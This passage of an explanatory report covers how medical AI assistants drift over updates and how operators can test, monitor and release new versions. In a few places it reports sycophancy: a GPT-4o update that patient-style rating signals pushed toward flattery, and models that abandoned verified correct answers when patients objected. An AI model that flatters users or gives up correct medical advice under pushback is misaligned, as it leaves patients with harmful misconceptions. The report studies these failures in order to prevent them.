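λ₁ usually falls as the group grows, so the formula doesn't imply that any assistant with millions of users must go wrong. Qiu and colleagues point out that a poll of 5 million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI averaged its users' opinions, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the expression would reduce to λ₂. The group would then go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether training treats 10,000 patients with the same misconception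 as 10,000 separate pieces of evidence or as one popular opinion.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on four topics, including population decline and a US court ruling on campaign finance. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's views back to them. On all four topics, the group ended up close to one extreme. In one run, opinions that began split between two camps were nearly identical after 200 rounds. The simulated people were told how far to trust the authority and never saw any new evidence, so they could reach agreement much more easily than patients would.

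The evidence from real chats is mixed. One study measured the variety of ideas in people's messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion, across about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. It also took a downward turn at each of the three dates when the site switched to a new model version. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

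Patients' questions can become less varied without becoming more mistaken, as would happen if patients stopped asking about useless remedies. The study also didn't look at health beliefs, and Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, so the last step of the loop still has the weakest support.

### AI-written text in medical records

A mistake can also get into training data without any patient believing it. Many hospitals now use AI to draft notes, and a later model may train on those notes. If an AI-drafted note lists a cold as the cause of the woman's cough and her doctor signs it without checking, a model trained on that note will learn from it as one more case of a cold.

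He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested an extreme version of this. They trained a model on real radiology reports and had it write new ones. They then trained a second model only on those reports, a third only on the second model's reports, and so on. Every model started from the same original weights, so any decline had to come from the training text.

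By the fourth round of AI-written reports, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the reports the researchers sampled. Common findings survived because each model was trained on many examples of them, while rare findings became rarer in every round until no examples were left.

In another experiment, each model was given real chest X-rays but learned to describe them from the previous model's reports. The share of reports that found nothing urgent, although the X-ray showed a serious problem, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Some of the paper's other figures are hard to reconcile. Detection of collapsed lungs falls from 82% to 30% in one analysis but rises from 34% to 95% in another, so the direction of the overall result is more reliable than its exact size.

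Two physicians also edited 100 discharge summaries until they were fit to use. They rewrote about 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries and about 88% from the last two models in the chain.

A sensible hospital wouldn't train only on AI-written text, and doctors correct some of the drafts they sign. He and colleagues found that mixing in real reports at each round slowed the decline, and that choosing the best AI-written reports helped further. Adding more AI-written text didn't prevent the decline. A hospital can make both remedies possible by recording which notes an AI drafted and whether a doctor changed them. Without that record, later developers won't be able to tell which notes are real observations.

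### Evidence from outside the loop

Medical beliefs differ from the political opinions in Qiu's simulation because trials, laboratory tests and guidelines can show that they are wrong. An operator can use this evidence to decide which answers to reward. If a clinician marks "yes, you can stop" as wrong, it no longer matters how many patients gave it a thumbs-up. In the lock-in model, λ₁ for that belief drops to almost zero. Alibaba's pharmacy service uses expert-reviewed cases in a similar way.

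This protection has to outweigh the influence of patient ratings. GPT-4o also had a main reward that discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI reported that other signals diluted it until it no longer worked well enough. An operator that adds patient ratings to its training should therefore check that the assistant still corrects common misconceptions, including when the patient objects.

Giving the assistant a trusted source when it answers helps but doesn't replace other safeguards. In Ping's trials, models given the verified answer still abandoned it after 6.3% of challenges. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends that health systems combine several safeguards, including testing with deliberate misinformation and checking answers against medical databases.

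Clinicians and guidelines can also be wrong or out of date, and experts correct only the answers they see. Experts would probably think to check whether the assistant tells people to stop taking their pills, but they might not think to check whether it agrees that grapefruit juice "does the same job" as the pills.

None of the studies described here shows the whole loop in a deployed medical assistant. HelpMum, in Nigeria, trained new models on answers from its own chatbots, which is one part of the loop, but the study didn't follow what users came to believe. The GPT-4o update shows that ratings can help change a deployed model within one release. OpenAI withdrew the update after a few days, which left little time for its errors to come back in users' questions.

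An operator could test whether its assistant spreads the misconception that normal readings mean a cure. After checking that both versions are safe, it could randomly give some users a version trained partly on patient ratings and others a version trained only on clinicians' judgments. Some months later, it could use its logs to count how many people in each group ask questions that assume normal readings mean a cure. If the assumption has become more common in the first group, the assistant is probably teaching it to them.

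## What is clinical drift, and how is it detected?

Clinical drift is a worsening of an assistant's advice, which can happen even if no patient has taught it anything false. It can come from changes in the model, in the people who use it, or in medicine. Operators need to know the cause because the remedies differ. For instance, going back to an earlier version can undo a bad update, but it won't help if a guideline has changed.

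### New patients and new guidelines

Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant mostly answers questions from young adults with colds. The pharmacy then adds it to an app for older customers, many of whom take several medicines. The assistant now gets harder questions, even though the model hasn't changed.

Statisticians call a change in the mix of questions a change in P(x), where x is a question, including everything the patient has revealed, and P(x) is how often questions like it arrive. Suppose the assistant correctly answers 95% of simple questions but only 70% of harder ones from people on several medicines. If the harder questions are 10% of the total, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. If they rise to 30%, its accuracy falls to 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 70% = 87.5%, even though it would answer any given question as well as before.

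When medical knowledge changes, the right answer to the same question can change. This is a change in P(y | x), the probability that y is the right answer given question x. For example, when the American threshold for high blood pressure fell in 2017, the right answer to whether 135/85 was high changed from "no" to "yes". An unchanged model that still answered "no" would have drifted, because its answer was now wrong.

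*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on 512 questions where the medical consensus had changed, and all eight relied on outdated knowledge. Giving a model the new guideline helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revised recommendations, giving them the old version of each and evidence from the guideline that revised it. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the revision in 98.0% of cases but fully applied it in only 77.9%. Common errors across the study included leaving out an important condition and applying the advice to the wrong group of patients.

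An incomplete answer can still be safe, and 91.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically correct. But when two clinicians checked 300 answers in the study, they judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically wrong. Telling a smaller model to prioritize the revised evidence reduced how much outdated advice it kept, but didn't significantly increase how often it applied the whole revision.

### Changes to the model

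A telehealth company may rent its model from a supplier that updates it without notice. The assistant might ask people with a cough whether they are short of breath one week, then suggest cough syrup without asking the next. The company hasn't changed anything, so its staff have no reason to run a test.

Retraining can also change an assistant's tone, caution or sense of urgency while its facts stay correct. Suppose an operator fine-tunes its model to give shorter, calmer answers. A patient on lisinopril writes that her lips are swelling. The old version would have told her to get emergency help. The new one correctly says that the drug can cause swelling, but only suggests that she mention it to her doctor. A test of drug knowledge would not detect this change, because both versions would get full marks.

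### Small losses that add up

An assistant can also decline through a series of updates that each pass their test. Suppose an operator accepts an update if its accuracy is no more than 2 points below that of the version it replaces. Some allowance is reasonable, because the update may be faster or better at protecting privacy. This is what could happen over five updates:

| Version | Accuracy | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
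| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 92% | | |
| Update 1 | 90% | 2 points worse: pass | 2 points worse: pass |
| Update 2 | 88% | 2 points worse: pass | 4 points worse: fail |
| Update 3 | 86% | 2 points worse: pass | 6 points worse: fail |
| Update 4 | 84% | 2 points worse: pass | 8 points worse: fail |
| Update 5 | 82% | 2 points worse: pass | 10 points worse: fail |

Wrong answers have risen from 8 in 100 to 18 in 100, and the operator has followed its own rule every time. If it had also compared each update with the original, it would have stopped at update 2.

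Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem for diagnostic software. They tracked sensitivity, the share of sick people the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. The approval rule allowed a loss of up to 5 points on one measure if the other improved.

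Both measures fell from about 79% to about 72% over 200 rounds when the simulated regulator compared each update only with the last approved version. They stayed at about 78% when each update had to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version.

Comparing updates only with the original isn't enough either. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Under a rule that used only the original for comparison, both measures ended at about 75%, compared with 80% under the rule that used every approved version. The original was so weak that a later model could lose much of what its predecessors had gained and still pass. An operator should therefore compare each update with both the current version and a fixed earlier one, and replace the fixed one when a clearly better version comes along.

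Repeated testing also gives bad updates more chances to pass by luck. If each bad update has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Feng and colleagues' stricter rules limit this risk, but *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such limits hold only if P(x) and P(y | x) stay the same over the whole period. In the hardest simulation, which version was better kept changing. The strict rule ended at about 63% on both measures, while keeping the first model would have given 77%.

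These were simulations of software that gives a yes-or-no result. A chatbot has many more qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and caution, and an update can improve one while worsening another, so bio-creep may be harder to notice.

### How much have models' medical answers changed?

*The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* (Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested "GPT-4" on the same 191 questions from a British medical licensing exam in June 2023 and December 2024. Its score rose from 88.0% to 93.7% with the answer options shown, and from 68.1% to 81.7% without them. OpenAI hadn't disclosed its updates, so the researchers couldn't identify the cause. The questions were public and the model could browse the web, so it may have seen some of the answers.

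Other studies also found that performance changed under the same model name. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, GPT-4 classified what had happened to patients in a clinical trial. Its accuracy on the same data differed significantly across September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports different scores for the July and October 2024 releases of Claude 3.5. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) warns that reviews that pool studies of "GPT-4" may be averaging results from several different models.

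Newer models have often been better, but not on every question. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* (Ekenci and Altan, 2026) compared answers to the same 61 questions from GPT-4o in December 2024 and GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026. The number of fully accurate answers rose from 53 to 57, which could be due to chance, and none of the accurate answers got worse. Four of the eight original errors were still not fully corrected.

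In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Gemini changed its answer in 7 of 12 scenarios between April 2024 and March 2025, Copilot in 5 and ChatGPT in 4. Some changes brought the advice closer to the guidelines and others moved it further away. Because such changes can offset each other in an average score, an operator that looks only at the average could miss them.

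The evidence on caution depends on what researchers count. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from several companies 500 common health questions. They counted statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" as disclaimers, but not suggestions to see a doctor. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the one 2022 model they tested and 0.97% of those from the 2025 models. The rate fell from 57.2% in Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.1% in Gemini 2.0 Flash.

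Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted those suggestions as well and found that 97% of 908 answers from four models told the patient to consult a professional. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in Sharma's test, explicitly or urgently referred patients in 89% of its answers in this study. The two studies used different questions, since Reis and colleagues chose questions from people with undiagnosed symptoms, but models seem to have stopped saying they aren't doctors while still recommending that patients see one.

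The most worrying evidence comes from real use. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* analysed 15,555 health conversations that users had donated. Another company's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, and the researchers classed a conversation as high-risk if any answer scored 3 or less. These are the shares of high-risk conversations for three of the ChatGPT models:

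| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

The rise up to GPT-5.1 remained after the researchers adjusted for topic and country. Among 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about health, the share of high-risk conversations rose from 19.0% to 27.8%. But conversations with newer models also happened later, and people may bring harder problems to a chatbot as they come to rely on it. Longer conversations are also more likely to be classed as high-risk, because one bad answer is enough. The researchers therefore claim only that risk didn't decline as ChatGPT was upgraded. The GPT-5.2 figures are much less certain because they come from as few as 30 conversations in a country.

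### A panel for checking a model from outside

A hospital that rents a model usually can't inspect it or see when the supplier changes it. Medical laboratories have a similar problem with their machines, which they solve by regularly measuring a control sample of known value. Harada (2026), in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel*, proposes an equivalent for chatbots, a fixed set of 190 forced choices that a hospital can repeat after an update.

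For each choice, the model must imagine two things as solids of the same size, pick the harder one and state its confidence. Ten of the fifteen things are materials, from marshmallow to steel. The other five are life, kindness, silence, justice and death, which Harada chose because they come up in sensitive conversations, such as those about end-of-life care.

A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the choices into scores. If A has score a and B has score b, the probability of choosing A over B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give 50%, and a larger gap makes the choice more predictable. Harada then rescaled the scores so that marshmallow was 0 and steel was 100.

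ChatGPT 5.4, tested on 25 March 2026, put life at 6, kindness at 14, silence at 21, justice at 76 and death at 87. It made the same choice in all 64 pairs that Harada repeated. Changing the language or style of the instructions made no difference in a pilot test, but a broader change to the framing of the task reversed 3 of 36 choices. A hospital therefore has to keep the wording fixed, or it may mistake its own edit for a change in the model. A second model, run on a local computer, made the same choice in 58 of the 64 repeated pairs and rated a polycarbonate sheet harder than steel.

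It's unclear what a hospital should do if the score for death drops from 87 to 70, because nobody has shown that these scores predict good or bad advice. Harada presents a shift only as a reason to investigate. The study also tested ChatGPT in a single session and didn't repeat the panel after an update, so it hasn't shown that the panel detects drift. In an earlier pilot, life scored 25 and kindness 1, the reverse of their order in the main test, so the scores may move a lot for reasons unrelated to an update.

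The format would be more useful if the choices were medical. For example, a hospital could describe a patient on lisinopril with a swollen lip and ask whether she needs emergency care now or an appointment this week. Harada recommends that future panels measure qualities like urgency and that clinical experts help define them.

### Fixed test cases

To monitor an assistant, an operator could prepare 500 patient questions before launch, with marking schemes written by clinicians, and save the first version's answers. It could then ask the same questions through the app that patients use. It should do this every week, because testing only after announced updates will miss the unannounced ones. It should also ask each question several times, since a model's answers can vary by chance.

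If these test questions pass through the live service, they end up in the interaction logs, and the operator may later train on them. The model can then score well on the test without getting any better with real patients. The operator should label its test traffic, exclude it from training and regularly replace some of the questions.

The answer key can also be out of date or wrong from the start. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) checked a widely used test of medical calculations, whose answer key GPT-4 had helped to produce. At least 27% of the answers were probably wrong or impossible to work out from the information given. With the original key, leading models scored 16 to 23 points too low. An operator using such a key could reject a better model because its correct answers didn't match the key's mistakes.

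Test questions also usually lack the patient's history. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* re-rated 5,657 conversations, taking into account what the user had disclosed in earlier ones. About a quarter of those that had seemed safe were then rated high-risk. In one, ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting to someone who had had surgery on the small intestine. Some test cases should therefore include earlier conversations.

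### Control charts

A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits showing how far it normally varies by chance. Suppose clinicians mark 500 randomly chosen live answers every week and find 92% correct on average. The standard deviation of the weekly percentage is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500), or about 1.2 points. Limits are commonly set three standard deviations either side of the average, here at 88.4% and 95.6%. The chart would raise an alarm at 88% but not at 90%.

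To catch smaller losses, the operator can look for runs of consecutive weeks with below-average accuracy. If nothing has changed, each week has roughly a 50% chance of falling below the average, so eight in a row would happen only about once in 256 times. The operator also has to keep the original average on the chart, because if it recalculates the average after every update, accuracy can slide from 92% to 82% without crossing the limits.

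A change in patients can set off a false alarm. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes the same difficulty in laboratories, which track the moving average of patients' results to find faults in their machines. The average also moves with the season, patients' ages and the share of hospital inpatients. Separate charts for different kinds of question help avoid this. In the pharmacy example, the charts for simple and harder questions would stay flat at 95% and 70%, showing that the mix of questions had changed.

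### Clinicians' reviews and late results

The chart depends on clinicians agreeing about what is correct. When two doctors in Reis and colleagues' study rated how strongly answers referred patients to a professional, their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.76 across models, where 1 is perfect agreement. A stricter new reviewer could therefore lower the marks in a way that looks like drift. The operator can check by mixing undated old answers in with the new ones. If the old answers also get lower marks than before, the reviewing has changed.

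Clinicians can grade an answer within days, but patients' outcomes are known much later. Feng and colleagues give the example of a cancer blood test whose makers compare its results with diagnoses made over the next 30 months.

A good warning can also prevent the harm that would have shown it was needed. Suppose an assistant sends 100 patients with swollen lips to hospital, where treatment saves 10 who would otherwise have died. The records will then contain 100 warnings and no deaths. An operator that looked only at deaths would count every warning as a false alarm, and might train the model to give fewer. The operator should instead ask clinicians whether each warning was right given what the patient had written, or use the diagnosis made at the hospital.

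### Alerts on referrals and refusals

An operator can count the assistant's referrals to doctors and refusals to answer without waiting for anyone to judge its advice. A sudden jump in either can reveal an unannounced update within days. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that chatbots' refusals to recommend remedies clustered by date and by chatbot, and concluded that changes to the chatbots probably explained the refusals better than the health complaints did.

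These rates can also stay the same while the advice gets worse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients need emergency care, and the old version refers exactly those 50. If the new version refers 25 of them and 25 people with ordinary colds, the rate is still 5%. The operator should therefore track referrals separately for groups such as people on ACE inhibitors who report swelling. The operator also needs a fixed definition of a referral, since an alert that counted only disclaimers would have missed nearly all the referrals in the 2025 models.

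An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026) recommends linking each measure to an action agreed in advance. If emergency referrals fall, for example, a clinician could read 50 of the affected conversations the same day.

### Harmful drift or better medicine?

When a score falls, the operator can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time:

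| What the operator compares | What it keeps the same | What a lower score suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last year's questions and this year's | Model version and guideline | Patients now ask harder questions |
| Last year's guideline and this year's, as the answer key | Model version and questions | The advice is out of date |
| The old model version and the new one | Questions and guideline | The update made the advice worse |

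If the supplier has withdrawn the old version, the operator can still use the answers it saved at launch.

A changed answer may be an improvement even if it fails the test. If a new version starts classifying a blood pressure of 135/85 as high, its answer will be wrong according to a 2016 answer key. Ekenci and Altan avoided this problem by judging each set of answers against the guideline in force at the time. That shows whether patients were getting current advice, but not how much the model alone improved, because the guideline had changed too. Marking both sets of answers against both guidelines would help to separate the effects of the two changes.

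For each important change, a clinician should look for new evidence that justifies it and check that the evidence applies to the patient. European cardiologists kept the 140/90 threshold in their 2024 guideline, so an answer based on American guidelines could be wrong for a patient in Spain. The clinician should also check that the assistant has applied the whole revision, including any limits on who should get the treatment. If there is no new evidence, the update may have corrected a mistake in the old answer. If the old answer was not a mistake, the change is probably harmful, even if patients prefer the new answer, since they may rate an answer highly because it repeats a popular misconception.

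Answers that haven't changed need checking too. In both of Ekenci and Altan's rounds, ChatGPT described a broader role for radiotherapy in testicular cancer than the guidelines supported. A monitor that flags only changed answers would miss this, so whenever a guideline changes, the operator should reread every answer that depends on it.

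## How should an update be tested and released?

Suppose a pharmacy finds in its logs that its assistant often suggests cough syrup to people who take lisinopril or another ACE inhibitor. It trains a candidate version that asks which medicines a patient takes before recommending anything. The candidate probably fixes this problem, but it may have become worse at something nobody was thinking about. The pharmacy can check for such damage in stages, letting more patients use the candidate only if the previous stage went well.

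### Tests before any patient sees the candidate

The pharmacy starts with a regression test, which checks that the update hasn't worsened anything the previous version did well. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically running a frozen set of important cases, including past failures, whenever the model, its instructions or its documents change. The test checks for faults such as new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of private details, but doesn't require the new answers to match the old wording.

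The pharmacy must keep these cases out of training, and it shouldn't use them to choose between candidates either. If it trains ten candidates and picks the one with the highest score, the winner's score is probably due partly to luck. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured this effect on five collections of prediction tasks. Under a rule that accepted any update with a better validation score, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on separate test data. The share was 38% to 64% among updates whose validation score had risen by half a point or less, and at most 4% among those that had gained more than two points.

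Sunaryono's alternative is to choose the update on one part of the data, test it on another, and accept only gains clearly larger than chance. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less, and to zero on 12 clinical tasks. The models were classifiers rather than chatbots, but a pharmacy that picks the highest-scoring chatbot has the same problem.

The test set needs version numbers too. In October 2026, *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models against Australian clinical policy, corrected an answer on acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline. It had stored the models' replies, so they could be marked again without rerunning the models.

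It is also hard to predict which individual cases an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, reliably identified them. The pharmacy therefore has to check separate patient groups and individual answers.

Suppose 50 of the pharmacy's test cases are in Spanish. The candidate gets five wrong that the old version got right, and two right that the old version got wrong. The net loss of three cases, or 6 percentage points, isn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 4. A rule that blocks only significant losses would let the candidate through. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) warns against this rule and proposes keeping the old version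 unless the evidence rules out more than a small loss in every group. Under that proposal, the pharmacy would need to collect more Spanish cases before it could release the candidate to Spanish speakers.

Language should be checked separately because developers train most models mainly on English. Workum, van de Sande and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging the gap* that writing the instructions in English and asking the model to translate its answer often works better.

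### Reviewing only the answers that changed

Clinicians can save a lot of time by reviewing only the cases where the two versions give different advice. Suppose both versions answer the same 10,000 questions and their advice differs in 400. Even if every change were for the worse, accuracy couldn't have fallen by more than 4 percentage points. If clinicians prefer the new advice in 240 cases and the old advice in 100, and see no difference in 60, the new version is better in a net 140 cases, or 1.4% of the total. They should still find out what went wrong in the 100 cases where they preferred the old advice, since a few of those may be emergencies.

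Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, turned this idea into a formal test. In experiments on classification models, 56% of harmless updates passed without any human review because the old and new versions rarely disagreed. When the test needed human judgments, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 when reviewers judged cases regardless of whether the versions agreed.

Balachandran's guarantee doesn't cover open-ended chat, where two answers almost never match word for word. The pharmacy could reduce each answer to a few decisions, such as whether the patient should stop a drug, see a doctor or go to hospital, but it would then miss changes in tone or explanation. The method also can't find an error that both versions make.

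Some companies combine automated and human review. Abridge, which makes software that drafts clinical notes, says it uses AI judges to check that new models are no worse than a baseline, then has its clinical staff review real examples.

### Running silently beside the old version

In silent running, or shadow mode, both the old and new versions receive patients' live questions, but patients see only the old version's answers. This can reveal faults that are rare in test sets and show whether the new version is fast enough. Shadow mode works less well for conversations. If the new version asks a patient what medicines she takes, she never sees the question, so the pharmacy can't learn how the new version would have responded to her answer.

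Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, used shadow mode to study AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and ran it silently for the rest. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts left nearly as many of the problems unresolved as those who didn't. Penda's staff judged the alerts generally good, so they coached clinicians to act on them, and the number of unresolved problems fell.

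### How many clean cases are enough?

Before this rollout, Penda had audited 100 random cases from an earlier version of the tool. Staff could rate 99 of them and found no unsafe responses. This is encouraging, but it can't rule out a serious error that happens in 1 case in 100.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

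(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For a service with 1,000 conversations a day, roughly the number of visits Penda handles, the limits are:

| Cases reviewed, with no errors | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Errors this could still mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 30 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 a day |
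| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

At five minutes a case, reviewing 30,000 cases would take clinicians 2,500 hours. The calculation also assumes that the cases are a random sample of real use and that reviewers notice every error.

For a known danger, the pharmacy can do better by testing the relevant cases directly. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 involves a swollen lip in someone on an ACE inhibitor. If the candidate handles 3,000 varied examples correctly, the upper limit on its failure rate in such cases is 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10 million conversations overall. This works only for dangers that someone has thought of, and only if the examples resemble what patients write.

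### A small release, a stopping rule and a way back

The candidate then goes to a small share of users, typically 3% to 10% according to the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026). If its measurements fall outside set limits, the system automatically returns everyone to the old version. A small share exposes fewer patients to errors, but rare errors take longer to find. If the pharmacy handles 1,000 conversations a day and sends 5% of them to the candidate, it would need 60 days to collect 3,000. The pharmacy can increase the share in steps, but it has to keep checking after full release.

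Live use can also reveal problems that earlier tests missed. At Penda, staff who watched clinicians at work found that the tool was often too slow to be useful, because so many people were using it at once. Engineers rewrote the code and cut the average response time to under three seconds.

Korom and colleagues, from Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who rated a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. But 3.8% of those clinicians' patients later said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. A later randomised trial at Penda also found no significant difference in how often treatment failed. An operator that measures only the quality of answers may therefore overestimate the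 benefit to patients.

Developers can't rely on users to report problems with an update. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European hospital that tried an assistant with 28 doctors for a month and then opened it to the whole hospital, where 1,028 people used it. Voluntary feedback fell once using the assistant became routine.

The pharmacy should write its stopping rule before the release, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the candidate. It might go back to the old version after one confirmed case in which the candidate missed an emergency that the old version would have caught. For more common errors, it needs a statistical rule. If it runs an ordinary 5% significance test daily for 20 days and acts on the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 25%. Balachandran's test avoids this by using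 wider margins that remain valid however often the pharmacy checks the results.

The pharmacy has to keep the old version running, along with its instructions and sources, so that it can switch back quickly. Switching back doesn't help patients who have already followed bad advice, so staff should use the logs to find and contact them. Staff should also keep the candidate's bad answers out of the next training set.

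### Dynamic deployment

All these steps assume that an update is finished before it is tested and released. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) instead proposes studying the whole service as it changes. In this approach, called dynamic deployment, the intervention includes the model, its users, the interface and the update process. The system keeps learning from signals such as patient outcomes, expert review and user feedback, while researchers continuously measure how well it works.

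One proposal is to study a continually updated assistant in an adaptive trial, in which rules set in advance allow changes as results come in. Some early-stage drug trials have worked this way for more than 30 years, using each patient's result to adjust how the next patients are assigned. A pharmacy chain could randomly give some branches an assistant that it retrains every month and give the others a fixed version. The trial would measure whether patients do better with the continually updated assistant, rather than whether a particular version is safe.

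| | Fixing a version and re-approving each change | Dynamic deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the evidence describes | One version | The service and its way of updating |
| Correcting a known error | Waits for the next approval | Can happen during the trial |
| Finding the cause of harm | Easier, because the model stayed the same | Harder, because several things changed together |
| Main danger | Patients keep getting outdated advice | A bad update reaches patients before anyone notices |

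Rosenthal and colleagues present a framework but no trial results. They acknowledge that the risks may outweigh the benefits for fully autonomous systems. This could exclude many patient chatbots, because no clinician reads their answers before the patient does. The framework is better suited to a tool like Penda's.

The results may describe a version that nobody uses any more, but this objection also applies to trials of fixed versions. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Penda's later trial, which covered nearly 10,000 visits, tested GPT-4o. By the time the results appeared in the summer of 2026, about a year after the last patient enrolled, OpenAI had released several newer models. The review *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* suggests platform trials, which can add a new model version as another group and retire old ones under a single plan.

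Under dynamic deployment, a trial evaluates the updating process, which continues after any one version is replaced. Each version still needs tests before release, because the trial provides less evidence about any one version than about the service as a whole. Suppose a year-long trial covers 12 monthly versions and 36,000 conversations without a serious error. The upper limit on the serious error rate is 1 in 12,000 for the whole service, but 1 in 1,000 for the latest version, which was used in only 3,000 of those conversations.

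### Are the patients research subjects?

Patients who get the candidate version may be part of an experiment without knowing it, as customers may have been in Alibaba's live test. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* also warns that in adaptive trials, an update could put patients at risk before anyone has validated it.

Penda had ethics committee approval and relied on its general consent form, which covers research on de-identified data. The analysis included only the 78% of eligible visits in which patients had agreed to the form. The committee didn't require separate consent because the data were routine and patients received the same care they would have received in the rollout anyway. Patients could refuse to let their data be used for research, but they could still be seen by a clinician who used the tool.

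Defenders of live testing can reply that releasing an update to everyone at once is also an experiment, but one that exposes more people and has no comparison group. This is a good reason to compare versions, though it doesn't justify testing them on patients without telling them. A pharmacy could put a notice in its app, let people stay on the old version and ask an ethics committee to review the plan. If it has reason to think one version is riskier, it should ask each patient for explicit consent.

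### MedLog, a standard record of each use

Hospitals have no standard way to log what their AI models do. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose one called MedLog, in which software creates a record each time a medical model runs. Each record has nine fields, shown here for a daughter who asks about her mother's cough:

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Header | Time, server and record number |
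| Model | The exact version |
| User | The daughter's account |
| Target | Her mother |
| Inputs | The question, the assistant's instructions and the list of medicines |
| Internal artifacts | The guideline passages the software retrieved |
| Outputs | The answer the daughter saw |
| Outcomes | A later switch to another drug |
| Feedback | A thumbs-up |

Software can add the last two fields weeks later. Separate fields for the user and the target would also keep the mother's illness out of the daughter's medical history.

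Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four places. In an intensive care unit in Bern, the records showed that 16.5% of a warning system's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already watching closely, so the hospital stopped sending those alarms. The records also showed that, even in patients who were about to deteriorate, the predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as their last blood test got older. Staff couldn't see this fault at the bedside, and a low score could just mean that nobody had tested the patient recently. In New York, a model that predicts missed appointments became less accurate during severe weather.

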